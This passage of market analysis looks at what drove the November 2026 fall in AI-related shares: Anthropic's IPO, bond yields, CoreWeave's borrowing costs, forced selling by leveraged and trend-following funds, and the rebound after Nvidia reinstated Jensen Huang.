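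The percentages understate the possible effect, because a few sales at a lower price reduce the value of all of a company's shares. Suppose, generously, that each dollar taken out of the market reduces its value by $5, and that buyers raised the full $119.5 billion by selling shares in the S&P 500. The index would have lost about $600 billion, or 1% of its value, but it fell 8.61% that week. If all the selling had been in the 41 AI-related companies, they would have lost about 2%, while the semiconductor index lost 17%. To explain the S&P 500's entire loss that week, each dollar taken out would have had to reduce the index's value by about $44.

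Companies also return money to investors. Nvidia alone reported returning $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends in the quarter to October. At that rate, it would return as much in ten months as Anthropic raised in its public offering.

The timing also counts against the argument. Investors who wanted shares in the offering had most reason to raise cash on Tuesday and Wednesday, before Anthropic set the price, but the Nasdaq lost only 0.3% over those two days. US sellers receive their money one business day after a trade. Anthropic had completed the offering by Friday evening, so buyers who had to sell other shares to pay for it needed to do so by Thursday, unless they borrowed the money in the meantime. Sales on Friday would have been too late to pay for the offering, but Friday was by far the worst day of the week.

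Some investors had probably raised more cash than they needed. Buyers had ordered six times as many shares as were available, so most must have received fewer than they asked for. Those who had sold other holdings to pay for a larger allotment had money left over on Thursday morning. This may have contributed to Nvidia's early gain of nearly 5%, which did not last until the close.

Anthropic's own shares fell 8.5% on Friday, more than the technology sector as a whole. If investors had been selling other AI shares because they preferred Anthropic, its shares should have fallen less than most.

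Large withdrawals from AI funds before Thursday, along with large purchases of Anthropic, would be direct evidence for the argument. The Straits Times gives no figures for either, and Ellerbroek did not say which shares investors had sold. It remains plausible that investors selling other shares to buy Anthropic put a little extra pressure on prices, mainly on Monday and Thursday, when AI shares fell and buyers could still have been raising money.

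A more serious version of the argument concerns shares that had not yet reached the market. Existing owners, including staff and early backers, kept about 94% of Anthropic, and many of them will eventually want to sell. Funds that track the Nasdaq 100 will also have to sell some of their other holdings when Anthropic joins the index, which could not happen before about 10 December. Investors who expect these sales may sell first. But Anthropic had announced its plans before the week began, so this future supply was hardly news on Friday.

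### Doubts that neither event could settle

Ellerbroek's other remarks suggest a better explanation. In the same interview, Ellerbroek expected spending on data centres to grow more slowly than a month or two earlier, because the centres would cost more and take longer to build, and also mentioned the midterm elections and Nvidia's crisis. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer of Treasury Partners, gave a similar account on Friday, when, according to 凤凰网, he said that investors were repricing AI because of slower data-centre construction, fewer sources of money and weak growth in technology profits.

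Saperstein's last point makes more sense as a forecast than as a description of Nvidia's latest results, since the company's profit had just doubled. Investors pay for future profits, and Nvidia's outlook for the next quarter implied that its profit per week would stop growing for a while.

The $119.5 billion Anthropic raised in its record IPO could help with the second point, the lack of money. Anthropic rents computing power, so it could spend the cash with neoclouds and hyperscalers, which could then order more chips. But the sum is small compared with the industry's spending, and would cover only about 14 weeks of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the rate of the quarter to October. A strong developer also doesn't guarantee a weak neocloud's debts. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius both fell steeply on Thursday while Anthropic was making its debut.

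Judging by other companies' shares, investors still rewarded good news from companies that do not depend on the construction of data centres, but were less willing to reward it from companies that supply them. Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity software, rose 6.42% on Thursday after raising its forecast. Take-Two, the publisher of Grand Theft Auto VI, rose 0.65% on Friday after record first-day sales, although the S&P 500 lost 3.70%. The network equipment maker Cisco had lost 6.2% on 13 November after strong results and a higher forecast, though Kiplinger thought that some of the loss might have been profit-taking after a strong year.

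These are only a few examples, but they fit the pattern of 5 November, when AppLovin soared and chipmakers fell. Anthropic is between the two groups. It earns money from people who use AI, which helps to explain its gain on Thursday, when the Nasdaq fell 2.25%. But it also needs new data centres to grow, and a slower buildout would limit how many customers it could serve.

Doubts about data centres do not fully explain the fall. On Thursday, the consumer discretionary and health care sectors of the S&P 500 fell the most. Hospitals and drugmakers do not depend on Texas issuing permits for data centres, and few of their shareholders would have sold to buy Anthropic shares. Xinhua attributed that day's broad selling to fears that the Federal Reserve would keep raising interest rates.

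## What part did interest rates and borrowed money play?

Xinhua blamed Thursday's broad selling on fear of higher interest rates. Such fear can hurt shares because higher government bond yields reduce what future profits are worth today, and more expensive loans limit how much companies can build. When prices fall, investors who have borrowed to buy shares, and funds that trade by fixed rules, may have to sell regardless of what they think of the companies.

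Government bond yields explain little of the fall in AI shares, and on both of November's worst days they moved in the wrong direction to explain it. The cost of credit explains more, although lenders had become wary of the weakest AI companies well before 20 November. Forced selling probably made the fall larger, but there are few figures on it.

### What investors expected from the Federal Reserve

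By 19 November, traders saw about a 94% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point at its 8–9 December meeting, The Straits Times reported. They also saw a small but growing chance of a half-point rise. Consumer and producer prices had been rising faster, and analysts expected the Fed's preferred measure of inflation to show core prices up 3.2% from a year earlier, against a target of 2%. Only 203,000 people had newly claimed unemployment benefits in the latest week, so the labour market gave the Fed little reason to wait.

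Two Federal Reserve officials linked AI to inflation that Thursday. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, warned that data-centre construction, and spending by consumers who count on future wealth, could easily overheat the economy. He said the Fed's job was to prevent that, according to Xinhua. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said the AI buildout was adding to inflation.

These remarks gave investors in AI shares a particular reason to worry. Data centres compete with other buyers for electricians, transformers and power, which raises prices. If the Fed responds with higher rates, the companies that borrow to build data centres pay more for their loans. But a fall in share prices reduces the Fed's need to raise rates, because shareholders who feel poorer spend less.

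Traders had treated the December rate rise as almost certain since at least Thursday, so it was hardly news by Friday. But on Friday Anna Paulson said she would consider raising rates at consecutive meetings. That pointed to a longer series of rises, which would affect a company's borrowing costs over several years more than one quarter-point rise. Other news that day suggested less inflation. In the University of Michigan's survey, consumers expected prices to rise by 3.7% over the next year, down from 4.7% a month earlier.

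### How much higher yields take off a share's value

Discounting a future payment to its value today follows this formula:

present value = C ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here C is the payment, r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the payment arrives. The yield on 10-year US government bonds closed at 4.84% on 5 November and 5.05% on 19 November. At those rates, $100 due in ten years is worth:

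100 ÷ 1.0484¹⁰ = $62.34

100 ÷ 1.0505¹⁰ = $61.10

The rise in yields therefore cut the value of that $100 by 2.0%. If the $100 were due in 30 years, its value would have fallen by 5.8%.

A share is a claim on profits in every future year, so a single payment is only a rough guide. If a company's profits grow at a steady rate g for ever, and shareholders receive all of them, its shares are worth next year's profit divided by r − g, where r is the discount rate. For a share, r is the government bond yield plus a risk premium, the extra return that investors want for holding something less safe than the bond. Suppose the premium is 4 percentage points and profits grow by 5% a year. At a bond yield of 4.84%, the discount rate is 8.84% and the shares are worth 26.0 times next year's profit. At a yield of 5.05%, they are worth 24.7 times, or 5.2% less.

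Even this larger figure is small compared with the losses of AI shares. The semiconductor index fell 17.13% in the week to 20 November alone. The discount rate also can't explain why AI shares moved so differently. In the week to 13 November, Nvidia fell 12.75% and AMD rose more than 18%, although the same government bond yield applied to both.

The Nasdaq as a whole fell 1.8% between the closes of 5 and 19 November, and the close match with the ten-year example's prediction is mostly a coincidence of dates. The index rose 3.4% and then fell 5.0% over that period, which excludes both days when it fell more than 5%.

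The 10-year yield fell on both days. It dropped by 6 basis points on 5 November, and Xinhua reported that it dropped by as much as 14 basis points, to 4.91%, on 20 November. A move from 5.05% to 4.91% raises the present value of a payment due in ten years by 1.3%. If nothing else had changed that Friday, AI shares should have gained a little.

Yields fell partly because investors who sold shares bought government bonds for safety, so the yield is a poor measure of what had worried them earlier in the week. But when fear of inflation or of the Fed starts a sell-off, bond prices usually fall along with share prices, and on Friday bond prices rose. High yields also had not prevented the Nasdaq from reaching a record in October, and the 10-year yield was lower when shares fell in November than at its October peak of more than 5.30%.

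Higher rates fit the broad losses from Tuesday to Thursday better, but some of that selling had other causes. AMD lost about 7.7% on Thursday after the investigative outlet Hunterbrook said its affiliated fund had bet against the company's shares.

A higher risk premium could still explain Friday's fall. In the example above, the 10.73% fall in the semiconductor index would require the discount rate to rise by about half a percentage point in a day. Since the bond yield fell, the risk premium would have to rise by about 0.6 points. But nobody can observe the premium on shares directly, and lower profit forecasts would produce the same fall in price. The premium on bonds is much easier to see, because the borrower has promised fixed payments and anyone can compare the bond's yield with the yield on government bonds.

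### What lenders charged CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the clearest case because it is large, it borrows heavily, and investors trade its bonds and default swaps. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Including other obligations, the total is more than $51 billion, according to *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026), which cites CNBC.

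| Time in 2026 | Bond yield | Price of five-year default swaps, basis points |
|---|---:|---:|
| June | 9.675% at issue | |
| Mid-October | about 15% | peak above 1,140 |
| 5–6 November | above 16% | 1,267.9 |
| Late November | about 18% | 1,314 |

The yields for June and mid-October come from EconoTimes. The early November yield is for a bond due in 2032, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). The last row comes from *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026), and its yield is for bonds due in 2031. Different bonds from the same company can have somewhat different yields, so the column is a better guide to the direction of the changes than to their exact size.

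Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence told CNBC that a swap price of 1,000 basis points or more is generally a sign of credit distress. CoreWeave's swaps passed that level in mid-October. On 5 November, insuring $10 million of its debt cost almost $1.27 million a year. Insuring the same amount of the chipmaker Intel's debt cost about $150,000, also a record, according to The Straits Times.

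CoreWeave's bond yield rose by more than 5 percentage points between June and mid-October, and by about 3 more in the following six weeks. Government bond yields can't explain this rise. The 10-year yield moved by only about half a point between its October peak and 5 November, while investors were demanding about 11 points more from CoreWeave than from the US government.

The swaps reached a record price of 1,314 basis points on 25 November, so on 20 November they cost at most that much, which was 46 basis points more than on 5 November. The price may have dropped after CoreWeave's forecast of 10 November and then risen again, but by 20 November lenders' opinion of CoreWeave wasn't much worse than it had been two weeks before. Investors who sold AI shares that day because of CoreWeave's debts were reacting to a danger that had been visible in the bond market for more than a month.

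### What a 68% chance of default means

Prior writes that the price of 25 November implied a 68% probability of default within five years. The calculation behind such figures is simple. The seller of a swap needs to collect enough each year to cover the chance of a default multiplied by the loss it would cause. If s is the yearly price and R is the fraction of the debt that lenders would recover, then:

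probability of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5s ÷ (1 − R))

Traders often assume that lenders recover 40% of what they are owed after a default. With s = 0.1314 and R = 0.4, the formula gives a 67% chance of default, close to Prior's figure. If lenders recovered only 20%, the same price would imply a 56% chance. CoreWeave's ordinary bondholders could recover little because the company has pledged many of its chips to other lenders, and old chips lose value quickly.

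Even the lower figure is higher than the probability of default that sellers of default insurance expect, because they charge for taking the risk as well as for the average loss. The price shows that investors considered default a serious possibility, but not that they thought it more likely than not.

CoreWeave's accounts help to explain why lenders and the company's admirers disagree. Revenue in the third quarter was $3.66 billion, 168% more than a year earlier. Customers had also signed contracts for $132.5 billion of services that CoreWeave had yet to provide, about ten times the revenue it expected for 2026. But interest cost the company $846 million, or 23% of revenue, and it lost $709 million. Without the interest, it would have made a small profit, before any change in tax. To earn the $132.5 billion, CoreWeave first has to pay for more buildings and chips, and it has to borrow much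 of the money to do so.

### How dearer loans reduce orders for chips

At a yield of 16%, CoreWeave's 2032 bond costs roughly $77 for each $100 of debt. The bond's holders bear the loss from that lower price, and the higher yield affects CoreWeave only when it needs a new loan.

Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, so a company that borrows to buy them has to repay the loan quickly, which limits the effect of the interest rate. The table shows the yearly payment on a $1 billion loan repaid in five equal instalments.

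| Interest rate | Yearly payment |
|---|---:|
| 7.25% | $246 million |
| 8.3% | $252 million |
| 9.675% | $262 million |
| 16% | $305 million |
| 18% | $320 million |

The payment is 17% higher at early November's yield than at June's rate. A neocloud that earns $330 million a year from the chips, after running costs, could still afford the higher payment, but one that earns $280 million would have to raise its prices or cancel the order. The effects of credit costs and the political threat to data centres on share prices are hard to separate, because both do the most harm to companies that build with borrowed money.

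Companies can sell new shares instead of borrowing, but the fall made that more expensive too. CoreWeave has a programme to sell up to 35 million shares gradually in the market. At the 30 September share price, those shares would have raised about $3.0 billion. Prior gives a recent price of $44.15, at which they would raise about $1.5 billion. Stronger companies were also using shares to pay for construction. Oracle sold $20 billion of stock in the quarter to 31 August, when its spending exceeded the cash from its business by $5 billion. A fall in share prices can therefore slow the buildout, even if the reason for the fall was mistaken.

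### Which borrowers could still get money

Lenders were still financing AI despite the high yields on CoreWeave's bonds. In the week of 30 November, banks were due to start offering investors a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave at a yield of 7% to 7.5%, less than half the yield on its ordinary bonds. CoreWeave's chips and its contract with Meta secure the loan. If CoreWeave fails, these lenders have first claim on the chips and on what Meta pays to use them, so they depend more on Meta's finances than on CoreWeave's. Ordinary bondholders are paid after them, and each loan of this kind leaves less for the bondholders to recover.

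SpaceX, which makes rockets and builds data centres for AI, could also still borrow, but at higher interest rates. It paid 6.65% on the most expensive part of its first corporate bonds. By late October, it was set to pay as much as 8.75% on the most expensive part of a new $40 billion borrowing, according to *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt* (Hoffman, 2026).

On 20 November the analyst Luke Lango wrote that SpaceX had to raise the yield on a $32 billion debt sale to 8.3%. Interest at that rate is about $2.7 billion a year. Lichtenberg reported that Lango took the higher yield as a sign that the "capital spigot" was closing for weaker AI borrowers such as CoreWeave and Nebius. An investor who can lend to SpaceX at 8.3% will want a higher yield from a neocloud with more debt and fewer other businesses.

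On the same Friday, the investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs announced that they had priced about $44 billion of notes to buy chips and related equipment for SpaceX. The firms called it the largest financing of AI chips so far. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) reported that the sellers increased the amount because investors had ordered more notes than were on offer. EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX’s Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026) reported that the plan two days before was for $40.2 billion. BlackRock, Goldman's asset-management arm and clients of KKR had promised money at the start.

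An affiliate of Apollo buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX, which is due to start paying when the equipment arrives in the first half of 2027. SpaceX's rent repays the investors. Holders of the subordinated notes take the first losses, so they earn a higher yield than holders of the senior notes, who are paid first. The $32 billion in Lango's note may have been part of this $44 billion, but the reports don't make this clear. They also don't show whether 8.3% was the yield on the safest notes, the riskiest or all of them together. That yield wasn't clearly worse than the 8.75% that Hoffman reported for the most expensive part in October.

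Whatever its exact terms, the financing suggests that money for AI had not run out. The $44 billion is for Nvidia's newest chips and accompanying equipment. It equals about 40% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, and investors committed it on the day Nvidia's shares fell 14% and SpaceX's fell 7.69%, according to 凤凰网. By 4 December SpaceX had secured another arrangement with Apollo, worth up to $51.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026).

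Lenders were separating strong borrowers from weak ones. This explains neoclouds' steep losses since October better than government bond yields do, and it gives chipmakers a reason to expect fewer orders from neoclouds. It explains less well why the market fell so fast on 20 November, when the main credit news was that a very large deal had succeeded.

### What leveraged funds had to sell

Some selling on a bad day has nothing to do with anyone's opinion of AI. The amount that a leveraged fund has to sell after a fall follows from a short calculation. Let A be the fund's assets at the start of the day, L its multiple and r the index's return. The fund starts with exposure of L × A. By the end of the day:

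- its exposure has become L × A × (1 + r)
- its assets have become A × (1 + L × r), so it needs exposure of L × A × (1 + L × r)

Subtracting one from the other gives the trade that it must make:

L × (L − 1) × A × r

The Nasdaq 100 fell 5.61% on 20 November. A fund with $10 billion of assets that promises three times the index's daily return would have started the day with $30 billion of exposure. The fall would have cut its assets to about $8.32 billion and its exposure to $28.32 billion. To bring its exposure back to three times its assets, or about $24.95 billion, the fund would have had to sell about $3.4 billion.

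Funds that bet against an index also have to sell after it falls. For a fund that promises the opposite of the day's return, L is −1 and L × (L − 1) is 2, the same as for a fund that doubles the return. Both kinds of fund therefore sell after a fall and buy after a rise, so their trades don't cancel out. They trade mostly near the end of the day, when they can tell how large the day's move will be.

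Sales of $3.4 billion equal only about 0.01% of the Nasdaq 100 companies' value, which was roughly $36 trillion. If each dollar sold lowered the index's value by $5, the generous assumption used for Anthropic's offering, the sales would lower it by about 0.05%. The effect could be temporarily larger in the last minutes of trading, because many such funds sell at once and buyers need time to respond.

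Investors were adding money to leveraged funds even as falling prices required the funds to sell. The largest, ProShares UltraPro QQQ, aims for three times the Nasdaq 100's daily return. It reportedly took in about $5.2 billion in November, its inflows had lasted seven weeks, and it was trading more than 43% below its peak, according to The Culled Criterion's *Buying the Dip With Three Times the Leverage* (2026). Each new dollar lets the fund buy $3 of exposure, so the month's inflow let it buy about $15.6 billion of exposure. That offset some of the required selling, but the monthly total doesn't show how much money arrived on 20 November.

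These buyers took a larger risk than the multiple of three suggests. Suppose the index falls 10% one day and recovers fully with a rise of 11.1% the next. The fund loses 30%, then gains 33.3% on what is left, and ends 6.7% down. Repeated swings like those of November reduce the fund's value even if the index returns to where it started.

### Margin calls

An investor who buys shares partly with a broker's loan has to keep a minimum amount of their own money in the account. If the shares fall too far, the broker demands more cash (a margin call) and can sell the shares if the investor doesn't provide it.

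Suppose an investor buys $100,000 of shares, half with borrowed money, and the broker requires the investor's own stake to be at least 30% of the shares' value. If the shares fall to $65,000, the loan is still $50,000, so the stake is $15,000, or 23%. To get back to 30% without adding cash, the investor has to sell $15,000 of shares, nearly a quarter of what is left. If many investors do this at once, the price falls further and more investors receive margin calls.

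In this example, the first margin call comes after a fall of 28.6%. The Nasdaq was 13.5% below its record on 19 November, so someone who had bought a fund that tracks the index would not have faced one. By mid-November, Nvidia was already 31.9% below its October high, enough to trigger a call, and CoreWeave's shares had halved, which would have wiped out the investor's stake. Margin calls were therefore most likely among people who had borrowed to buy a few AI shares, and they may have had to sell other assets too to raise cash.

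The Gelonghui commentary that linked such forced sales to the drop in gold gave no figures for the sales. Margin debt figures are published monthly and with a delay, so nobody could check in November how much borrowing investors had repaid. Large funds' next reports of their shareholdings are due even later, in mid-February, Prior notes, and they list positions at the end of a quarter but not the reasons for any sales.

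### Option dealers

Demand for options rose sharply on 20 November, as the VIX's jump to almost 36 shows. Most investors buy options from dealers, who trade shares to protect themselves because they don't want to bet on the market.

A put option gives its holder the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. If the shares fall, the holder gains and the dealer who sold the option loses. The dealer can offset this loss by selling borrowed shares, which earns money when the price falls. At first the option may behave like a bet against 30 shares, so the dealer sells 30. After a steep fall, the holder is much more likely to use the option, which now behaves like a bet against 60 shares, so the dealer has to sell another 30 into a falling market.

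A dealer who has bought puts from investors does the reverse and buys shares as the price falls, which steadies the market. Dealers' hedging can therefore enlarge or reduce a fall, depending on which kind of position they hold more of overall. No figure for dealers' positions on 20 November shows which effect their hedging had. There is reason to suspect unusual trading that day because it was the third Friday of the month, when standard monthly options expire. Just before expiry, a small move in a share can decide whether an option is worth anything, so dealers may have to adjust their hedges quickly.

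### Funds that follow trends

Trend-following funds use preset rules to buy assets that have been rising and sell those that have been falling. A simple rule might be to sell when an index drops below its average over the previous 100 days. The fund can also sell borrowed shares or futures to profit from a further fall.

Goldman Sachs estimated that these funds had sold about $57 billion of shares in the month to 20 November. They had switched from owning US shares to betting $19 billion against them, according to BigGo Finance's *Goldman Sachs Panic Index Hits 9 Out of 10* (2026). Using a model, the bank estimated that they could sell another $65.8 billion even if the market stayed flat. Selling can continue in a flat market because the index stays below its average for weeks after a steep fall, and many funds adjust their positions gradually.

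By this estimate, trend-following funds were the largest sellers for whom anyone gave a number. Their $57 billion in sales is small compared with the S&P 500's loss of about $5.2 trillion in a week. If each dollar of sales again reduced the market's value by $5, the funds would have lowered the value of the index's companies by about $285 billion over the month, or 0.5%. The effect could have been larger when few others wanted to buy. But a model that infers trades from typical rules can miss what individual funds did, and the market rallied strongly the following Monday despite the prediction of further sales.

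The table separates what people measured or estimated from what they only supposed.

| Source of trading | Figure for November | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Investors buying a triple Nasdaq 100 fund | $5.2 billion of inflows | Reported for the month |
| Trend-following funds | $57 billion of sales in a month | Goldman Sachs estimate |
| Leveraged funds near the close | $3.4 billion of sales on 20 November per $10 billion in triple funds | Calculation from the funds' promise |
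| Margin calls | None | Suggested by commentators |
| Option dealers | None | Possible, direction unknown |

The breadth of Friday's late selling is a little more informative. People and funds that had to reduce all their holdings would cause such broad selling, but so would investors who were simply frightened. Leveraged funds tied to the Nasdaq 100 can't account for it alone, because they would have pushed the Nasdaq down much more than the Dow.

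### Why trading didn't stop

American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, unless the fall happens after 3:25 p.m. New York time. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The pause gives lenders time to collect cash and buyers time to assess the market before automatic orders push prices lower. The exchanges last used these halts in March 2020, when the index hit the 7% limit on four days.

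The S&P 500 closed at 7,175.83 on 19 November, so it would have had to fall 7%, to 6,673.52, to trigger a trading halt the next day. It closed that day at 6,910.39, down 3.70%. The 4.4% fall on 5 November was also too small to trigger one.

The Nasdaq fell further than the S&P 500 on both days, but its losses don't count towards the halt, and they were below 7% anyway. Because the S&P 500's other sectors fell less than technology on 20 November, technology shares would have had to lose about 16% to stop trading, and they lost 7.11%. Exchanges also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too quickly, but a share can lose 14% over a whole day, as Nvidia did, without necessarily triggering a pause.

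## What happened in the weeks after 20 November?

The Nasdaq rose 6.51% on Monday 23 November, its best day since April 2025, but gained only another 0.4% by Friday 4 December, when it closed at 24,186.78. The Dow recovered more slowly but kept rising for longer.

| Close | Nasdaq | Change | S&P 500 | Change | Dow | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fri 20 Nov | 22,617.73 | | 6,910.39 | | 48,147.33 | |
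| Mon 23 Nov | 24,089.56 | +6.51% | 7,237.17 | +4.73% | 49,595.31 | +3.01% |
| Tue 24 Nov | 23,733.53 | −1.48% | 7,201.09 | −0.50% | 50,018.70 | +0.85% |
| Wed 25 Nov | 23,585.80 | −0.62% | 7,182.78 | −0.25% | 50,182.95 | +0.33% |
| Fri 27 Nov | 24,129.50 | +2.31% | 7,297.49 | +1.60% | 50,774.94 | +1.18% |
| Tue 1 Dec (two trading days) | 24,800.05 | +2.78% | 7,404.20 | +1.46% | 50,935.33 | +0.32% |
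| Wed 2 Dec | 24,689.01 | −0.45% | 7,401.26 | −0.04% | 51,257.32 | +0.63% |
| Thu 3 Dec | 24,773.02 | +0.34% | 7,405.98 | +0.06% | 51,156.87 | −0.20% |
| Fri 4 Dec | 24,186.78 | −2.37% | 7,297.07 | −1.47% | 50,760.79 | −0.77% |

The closes for 23 November come from The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), those for 25 November from ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026), and those for 27 November from KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*. The December figures come from two Xinhua reports, *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) and *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Reversing the reported point changes gives the closes for 24 November and for 1 and 3 December.

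### Huang's return and Monday's rally

Before trading began on 23 November, Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang as president, chief executive and director. The board was satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Its investigation into a foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang would continue. The company also began looking for a chief compliance officer.

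Only days before Nvidia's board voted to reinstate Jensen Huang, its chair had said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). After that statement, Trump administration officials spent the weekend planning Huang's return and gave the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*.

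Nvidia's shares rose 31.48%, their largest daily gain since May 2003. The company's market value rose by $954 billion, a record for any listed American company, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Soars 1,471 Points as Huang Returns to Nvidia*. Nvidia had lost 23% the previous week and needed a gain of 29.9% to recover, so the rise slightly more than made up the loss.

The semiconductor index gained 14%. Micron rose about 19%, Marvell 18.37% and CoreWeave 22.32%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The VIX fell from 35.89 to 26.62, which corresponds to a drop in the S&P 500's typical daily move from 2.2% to 1.7%. The S&P 500 and the Dow left their corrections after one trading day, while the Nasdaq was still 750 points short of leaving its own.

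### The swings of Tuesday to Friday

AI shares fell again on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2%. At its low it was near 6,971, less than 1% above its close on 20 November, so almost all of Monday's gain had gone. It recovered to end the day down 0.25%, despite a report of higher inflation and President Trump's plans to escalate the trade war.

US markets closed on Thursday for Thanksgiving and opened for half a day on Friday 27 November, when trading was thin. Four out of five shares in the S&P 500 rose. Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management expected the rise to continue because investors who had quickly cut their technology holdings would have to buy them back, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). These purchases would reverse November's forced selling, but Slimmon did not estimate their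 size.

Over the week, the Nasdaq gained 6.68%, the S&P 500 5.60% and the Dow 5.46%. A summary published with the Reuters report mentions gains of 2.31%, 1.61% and 1.19% alongside the weekly gains, but those are for Friday alone. The Friday figures for the S&P 500 and the Dow were also calculated from preliminary closing levels that were slightly too high.

### How much of the loss the market recovered

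The table shows how much of the points lost between 13 and 20 November each index had regained.

| Index | Points lost | Regained by 23 Nov | Regained by 27 Nov | Regained by 4 Dec |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nasdaq | 2,518.54 | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| S&P 500 | 651.28 | 50% | 59% | 59% |
| Dow | 4,200.22 | 34% | 63% | 62% |

The Nasdaq made nearly all of its recovery on Monday 23 November and barely changed over the next three sessions. The Dow regained a third of its loss that Monday and almost another third over the same three sessions. Investors were therefore returning to banks, health companies and other businesses even on days when they sold AI shares.

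The Nasdaq had ended 2025 at 23,241.99, so Monday's close put it back in profit for the year. It was up 3.8% for 2026 by 27 November and 4.1% by 4 December. On 27 November it was still 12.6% below its October record:

(27,599.79 − 24,129.50) ÷ 27,599.79 = 12.57%

The Nasdaq needed to rise another 14.4% to reach its record. On 1 December it closed 40 points short of ending its correction, but its fall on 4 December left it 653 points short.

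Despite the rebound, the Nasdaq was still about 5% below its end-of-October level on 27 November. Reuters reported that it and the S&P 500 were heading for their worst November since 2008.

### What the timing shows about Nvidia's leadership

Thomas Martin of Globalt Investments told The Straits Times that Monday's rally confirmed the view that Huang is "uniquely important" to Nvidia and to AI shares. The size of Nvidia's gain supports this, but the evidence is weaker for the rest of the market because prices were already rising before the announcement.

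Index futures, contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date, trade before the stock market opens. The Associated Press's *U.S. futures climb as technology recovers from brutal sell-off last week* (2026) reports their gains as of 7:50 a.m. New York time. News of the reinstatement came later that morning, and Newsweek had published a report on it by 9:16 a.m.

| | 7:50 a.m. | Close |
|---|---:|---:|
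| S&P 500 | +2.9% (futures) | +4.73% |
| Nasdaq | +3.6% (futures on the Nasdaq 100) | +6.51% |
| Dow | +2.1% (futures) | +3.01% |
| Nvidia | +8.2% | +31.48% |
| AMD | +4.3% | +6.85% |
| Broadcom | +5.5% | +3.0% |

After its 14% fall on 20 November, Nvidia made up about 5.5% of the S&P 500. Its direct effect on the index was therefore:

- at 7:50 a.m., 0.055 × 8.2% ≈ 0.45 percentage points
- at the close, 0.055 × 31.48% ≈ 1.73 percentage points

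The other shares had contributed about 2.45 points to the index's gain before the announcement and 3.00 points by the close. The announcement therefore seems to have added about 1.3 points through Nvidia's shares and only about half a point through all the others. Broadcom, an Nvidia competitor, ended the day with a smaller gain than it had before the announcement.

If Huang had nothing to do with the early rise, his return raised the S&P 500 by about 1.8%, or 126 points, roughly a fifth of the 651 points the index had lost the week before.

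The true effect may be larger because investors could have anticipated Huang's return. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump had publicly called for it on Sunday. The board voted that evening, according to a Semafor report cited by Tangermann (2026) in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*. Nvidia's early gain was well above AMD's and Broadcom's, which suggests that some investors did expect the news. But even if Huang's return explained all of Monday's rally, it would account for only half of the previous week's loss.

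The market would probably have rebounded somewhat even if Nvidia had kept its interim chief executive. On Saturday Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle said it had the money to build the computing capacity it had promised OpenAI. Oracle's shares rose 12.3% on Monday. Oil prices fell by more than 3%, which eased fears of inflation a little. The S&P 500 had also fallen for seven days in a row, and on Friday Binky Chadha of Deutsche Bank had called the market "very oversold", as Lichtenberg reported.

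Huang's return could not undo the tighter export rules or end the accounting inquiry, both of which followed from the same affair or came to light during it. A partial recovery therefore does not by itself prove that the leadership crisis mattered little. The order of events is better evidence, because the Nasdaq had its first fall of more than 5% a week before Huang resigned and was already about 8% below its record on the day he left.

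Nvidia's leadership therefore probably explains between a fifth and a half of the loss in the week to 20 November. The lower end is more likely, given early futures prices and the other good news. It explains little of the decline since October.

Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, drew a different lesson. He told Kiplinger that Nvidia had lost $2.7 trillion in six weeks and "isn't suddenly worth 30% more today". A chief executive can add a lot to a company's value, but the factories, orders and chips had not changed between Friday and Monday.

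### Huang's testimony and the week to 4 December

In the following week, investors moved money from technology into health care and other cheaper shares. The Dow rose for seven trading days in a row from 23 November to 2 December, its longest run since May 2025. Revell (2026) reported in *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note* that the Dow ended November at 50,823.73.

Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% on 2 December after lawmakers said Huang's explanations had not convinced them. Jed Ellerbroek of Argent Capital told Xinhua that investors had decided to give Huang "a pass" but that lawmakers and regulators had not. He thought the market was struggling to price in the anger in Congress. The damage is hard to estimate because it depends on laws that Congress might pass, such as tighter limits on chip sales abroad.

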